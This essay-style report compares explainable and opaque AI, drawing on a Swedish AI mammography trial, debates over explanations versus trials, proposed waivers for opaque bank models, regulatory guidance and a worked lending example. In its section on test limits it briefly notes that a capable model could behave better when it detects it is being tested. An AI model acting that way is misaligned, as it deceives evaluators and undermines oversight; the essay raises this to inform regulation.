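A Swedish trial comes close to the kind of proof London has in mind. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each scan in the group without AI. In the AI group, the software assigned each scan to one radiologist or two and helped them detect cancers.

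| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

These figures imply that the radiologists found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, in groups of roughly 53,000 women. They also did less reading when they used AI. Neither patients nor doctors needed an explanation of how the software works internally to get this benefit.

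The trial mainly tested whether using AI would cause screening to miss more cancers that were then found later. The rate of such cancers was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the uncertainty range ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent, so the AI narrowly met their standard. The results concern detection rather than deaths, and some of the extra cancers detected might never have harmed the women. It is reassuring that the improvement appeared in invasive cancers and not in those that had stayed where they began, which are more often harmless.

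At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial supports using AI alongside radiologists and not in place of them.

Dana's bank could run a similar trial by randomly assigning applicants to the points table or the opaque model. To find out which refusals were mistakes, it would have to lend to some of the people each one rejects and wait years for the loans to end.

### Objections to the comparison with drugs

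Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply to London and to Ghassemi's group. They accept that explanations cannot replace trials, but see no need to choose between them, since a regulator can demand thorough testing and decide separately whether a use also needs explanations. Software that speeds up image reconstruction may not need explanations, but a tool that predicts complications might if doctors are supposed to judge the reasons for its prediction.

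Critics also think the comparison with drugs is misleading. Only trained specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because the operator has to understand enough to control the ways it can fail. Doctors accept some drugs whose workings are unexplained, but that does not make ignorance desirable. The critics would choose a transparent tool if it were nearly as accurate as an opaque one.

Cinà and colleagues point out that trials are slow and expensive, often include unrepresentative patients and quickly become outdated. Developers can save time by using explanations to discard implausible models before a trial. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand a system and justify their decisions. The experiments on doctors in the previous section give this claim only mixed support.

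A drug's effect also varies less from place to place than a model's accuracy does. Aspirin works in much the same way on patients in Malmö and Madrid, but a model trained on one hospital's scanners and records may perform worse on another's. London already calls for tests in several settings, which would partly address this objection but require more trials.

*"Just" accuracy?* objects that procedural fairness requires explanations when hospitals use AI to allocate scarce resources. If two patients need the last intensive care bed, the one refused it may accept that the model is accurate and still want to know whether it compared their chances of survival or their incomes. Lending is more like this case than like breast screening, because a patient and her radiologist both want the right diagnosis, whereas Dana and the bank may disagree about what counts as a good reason to refuse her.

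### Waivers for better models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a compromise for banks and insurers. As a strict starting point, supervisors could require that critical decisions use interpretable models, or opaque ones with sufficiently informative explanations. A bank that wanted to use a complex model would have to justify it by showing how much better it performed than simpler ones across scenarios with substantially different inputs, such as a recession and a boom.

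Supervisors could allow some models to fall short of the explainability standard. A model would qualify for this waiver only if it performed "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler, traditional models and its shortfall in explainability was limited. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that a complete ban could stop banks from managing risks well and serving customers better.

A waiver would come with safeguards. The examples on the right show how Dana's bank might apply them.

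| Safeguard | Example |
|---|---|
| Stability tests | score the same 1,000 test applicants every month and investigate any change; let an outside firm repeat the test |
| Monitoring of results | compare the predicted share of missed payments with the actual share |
| Human oversight | have an employee examine refusals close to the 8 per cent limit |
| Circuit breaker | stop automatic decisions if the refusal rate suddenly doubles |
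| Readiness to withdraw the model | keep the points table ready for use |

Human oversight is probably the weakest of these safeguards, because people in experiments often followed wrong advice. The circuit breaker is more dependable because nobody has to notice individual mistakes, but it reacts only to faults that change the totals.

The condition that the shortfall be limited is hard to apply because, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves note, there is no universally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete. The condition may also exclude the models with the strongest case for a waiver, if the most accurate models are the hardest to explain.

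They are more cautious about models that calculate a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. A bank saves money when its model estimates low risk, so an unexplained low estimate deserves suspicion. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain types of risk, or set a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its requirement. The floor limits the damage from a bad model even if nobody understands the model. If the standard method requires €100 million and the bank's model only €60 million, the present international floor of 72.5 per cent would raise the bank's figure to €72.5 million, and a floor of 85 per cent would raise it to €85 million.

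### Guidance for insurers and banks

According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, a July 2025 paper by the world's insurance supervisors gives insurers several options. An insurer could deploy only simple models, or use complex ones just to challenge and fine-tune traditional calculations. It could also deploy a complex model with SHAP or LIME, while recognising their limits. It should consider a simpler model where the risk is high or the explanations are poor. If it cannot reach the desired level of explainability, it should consider extra controls, such as human oversight, and document them. A system that meets unexpected conditions should fail safely or pass the case to a person.

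The United States asks for less. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) replaced guidance from 2011. It mentions "interpretability measures" once, listing them with comparison to other models as alternatives to examining a model's theoretical construction. It puts more weight on comparing a model's output with what later happened. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

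The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the US regulator of national banks, withdrew a handbook chapter and older instructions for examining credit scoring models. Examiners using the handbook were supposed to consider whether a model was explainable enough for its use. Credit law still requires US lenders to give applicants specific reasons, so the change mostly affects what bank supervisors check.

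The new US guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which include some of the models that are hardest to explain. The Federal Reserve describes them as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank has to choose controls for them under its general risk management. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use generative AI and AI agents.

*Guideline E-23*, from Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, will apply to banks and insurers from 1 May 2027 and cover both old and new modelling methods. How much explanation a model needs may depend on its purpose, its autonomy and its effect on customers. Under the guideline, institutions should consider alternative controls for black-box models, check independently whether their output is explainable enough for the intended use, and watch for declining performance. OSFI added guidance on explainability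 at the request of the institutions it supervises.

The Canadian guideline lets an institution approve a model with known weaknesses if it has measures to compensate for them or if the people responsible for the model justify using it anyway. The second option comes close to letting the institution exempt itself. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are stricter and require clearly superior performance.

### What finance professionals report

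Evite and colleagues asked their 20 interviewees to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed. Some ranked compliance low only because they took it for granted. Two project managers at one bank said that European authorities do not allow black box models in decision-making. But the banks in the European supervisors' workshops mainly used tree-based models for credit scoring, which suggests that banks may believe the rules are stricter than they are.

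One interviewee described an opaque credit model at a bank in Asia that used data such as app logins and cash machine visits. The bank's credit card base grew by 40 per cent afterwards. The business team could not understand the SHAP charts, so the developer translated them by hand into simple descriptions of how each input mattered. Another interviewee thought regulators in the region would ask how such models worked in a more mature market, but said "I don't really get the questions".

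The study shows how a waiver might work without a formal policy if the regulator does not ask for explanations. A larger customer base benefits the bank but is weak evidence that the model assesses people accurately. The interviewees also reported on their own work, and most came from European institutions.

### A waiver decision with numbers

Suppose 10,000 people apply to Dana's bank in a year, and 1,000 of them would default if given a loan. Each default costs €4,000. Refusing a reliable borrower costs €500, counting the bank's lost profit and the extra the borrower pays elsewhere. All figures are invented.

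| | Points table | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to people who default | 400 | 340 |
| Cost at €4,000 each | €1,600,000 | €1,360,000 |
| Refusals of people who would have repaid | 1,500 | 1,300 |
| Cost at €500 each | €750,000 | €650,000 |
| Total cost of errors | €2,350,000 | €2,010,000 |

The opaque model saves €340,000 a year. Against this, the supervisor should count what the opacity costs:

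> grant the waiver if: savings from fewer errors > cost of safeguards + (chance of a hidden fault × harm before the bank stops it)

If the safeguards cost €150,000 and there is a 5 per cent chance each year of a hidden fault that does €2 million of harm, the right-hand side is €250,000. The left-hand side exceeds this by €90,000, so the waiver is worth granting. It stops being worthwhile if the annual chance of a fault exceeds 9.5 per cent. A circuit breaker that halved the harm would raise that limit to 19 per cent.

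The result depends heavily on which interpretable model the opaque one is compared with. If the bank also tried an additive model and its errors cost €2,080,000, the opaque model would save only €70,000 more, which is less than the safeguards cost. A supervisor should therefore ask for the best interpretable model the bank can find before considering a waiver.

The calculation also gives no value to a refused applicant's understanding of the decision. The opaque model refuses 1,960 people. If society valued a full explanation at €50 for each of them, the €98,000 total would exceed the remaining benefit. Nobody knows the right figure, and supporters of a duty to explain might refuse to put a price on it. The chance of a hidden fault is also a guess, because the bank cannot count faults it has not found.

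### What a successful test can miss

A test shows how a model performed under the conditions of that test. The Swedish trial's results appeared in January 2026, about three years after the last women joined in December 2022. A hospital that buys a newer version of the software, or uses different scanners, cannot assume it will get the same benefit. Some financial models update themselves as new data arrives, so the model in use may no longer be the one that passed the test.

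Monitoring can catch such changes, but how quickly depends on the task. A hospital learns within about two years which cancers the screening missed. Dana's bank may discover only in the next recession that its model was trained on borrowers who had never lived through one. An interpretable model can fail in the same way, though an expert who reads it may see sooner which of its assumptions no longer hold.

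An average can also improve while some people do worse. Suppose 1,000 of the bank's 10,000 applicants are recent immigrants:

| Wrongful refusals | Points table | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Recent immigrants | 150 | 250 |
| Everybody else | 1,350 | 1,050 |
| Total | 1,500 | 1,300 |

The total falls by 200 while immigrants suffer 100 more wrongful refusals. The bank can detect this without an explanation of the model by counting errors separately for each group. The Swedish researchers did so by age and breast density and found consistent improvements. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that AI raised the share of cancers found among women with extremely dense breasts from 60 to 71.1 per cent.

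A model's errors are harder to measure in small groups. A group that made up 1 per cent of the Swedish women would have had about four cancers in each half of the trial, far too few to compare. Researchers also have to think of a group before they can count the model's errors on it, and a bank may hold no data on its customers' origin. Reading a model, or even an imperfect explanation of it, can suggest which groups to check.

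Ordinary trials cannot rule out very rare harms. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, its highest plausible failure rate is about 3/n, by a common rule of thumb. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, researchers would need about three million tests without one. That might be feasible for billing errors, but a single failure may be unacceptable in an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A person who wants such a weapon will also search for the unusual request that works. A capable model might also behave better in tests than in use if it can detect that it is being tested.

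### Assessors inside AI companies

A regulator could also ask for evidence other than test results. Amodei's proposals for federal legislation would place outside evaluators inside each frontier developer, with access much like an employee's. The evaluators could examine unreleased models, past incidents and how staff respond to warnings. When a danger is too rare to measure in a trial, their findings could be better evidence than a long record of accident-free tests.

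The evaluations' value to the public would depend on what the evaluators could publish. If a developer could redact the evaluators' reports, readers would have to trust conclusions based on evidence they couldn't see. A law could reduce this problem by letting a regulator read the full reports.
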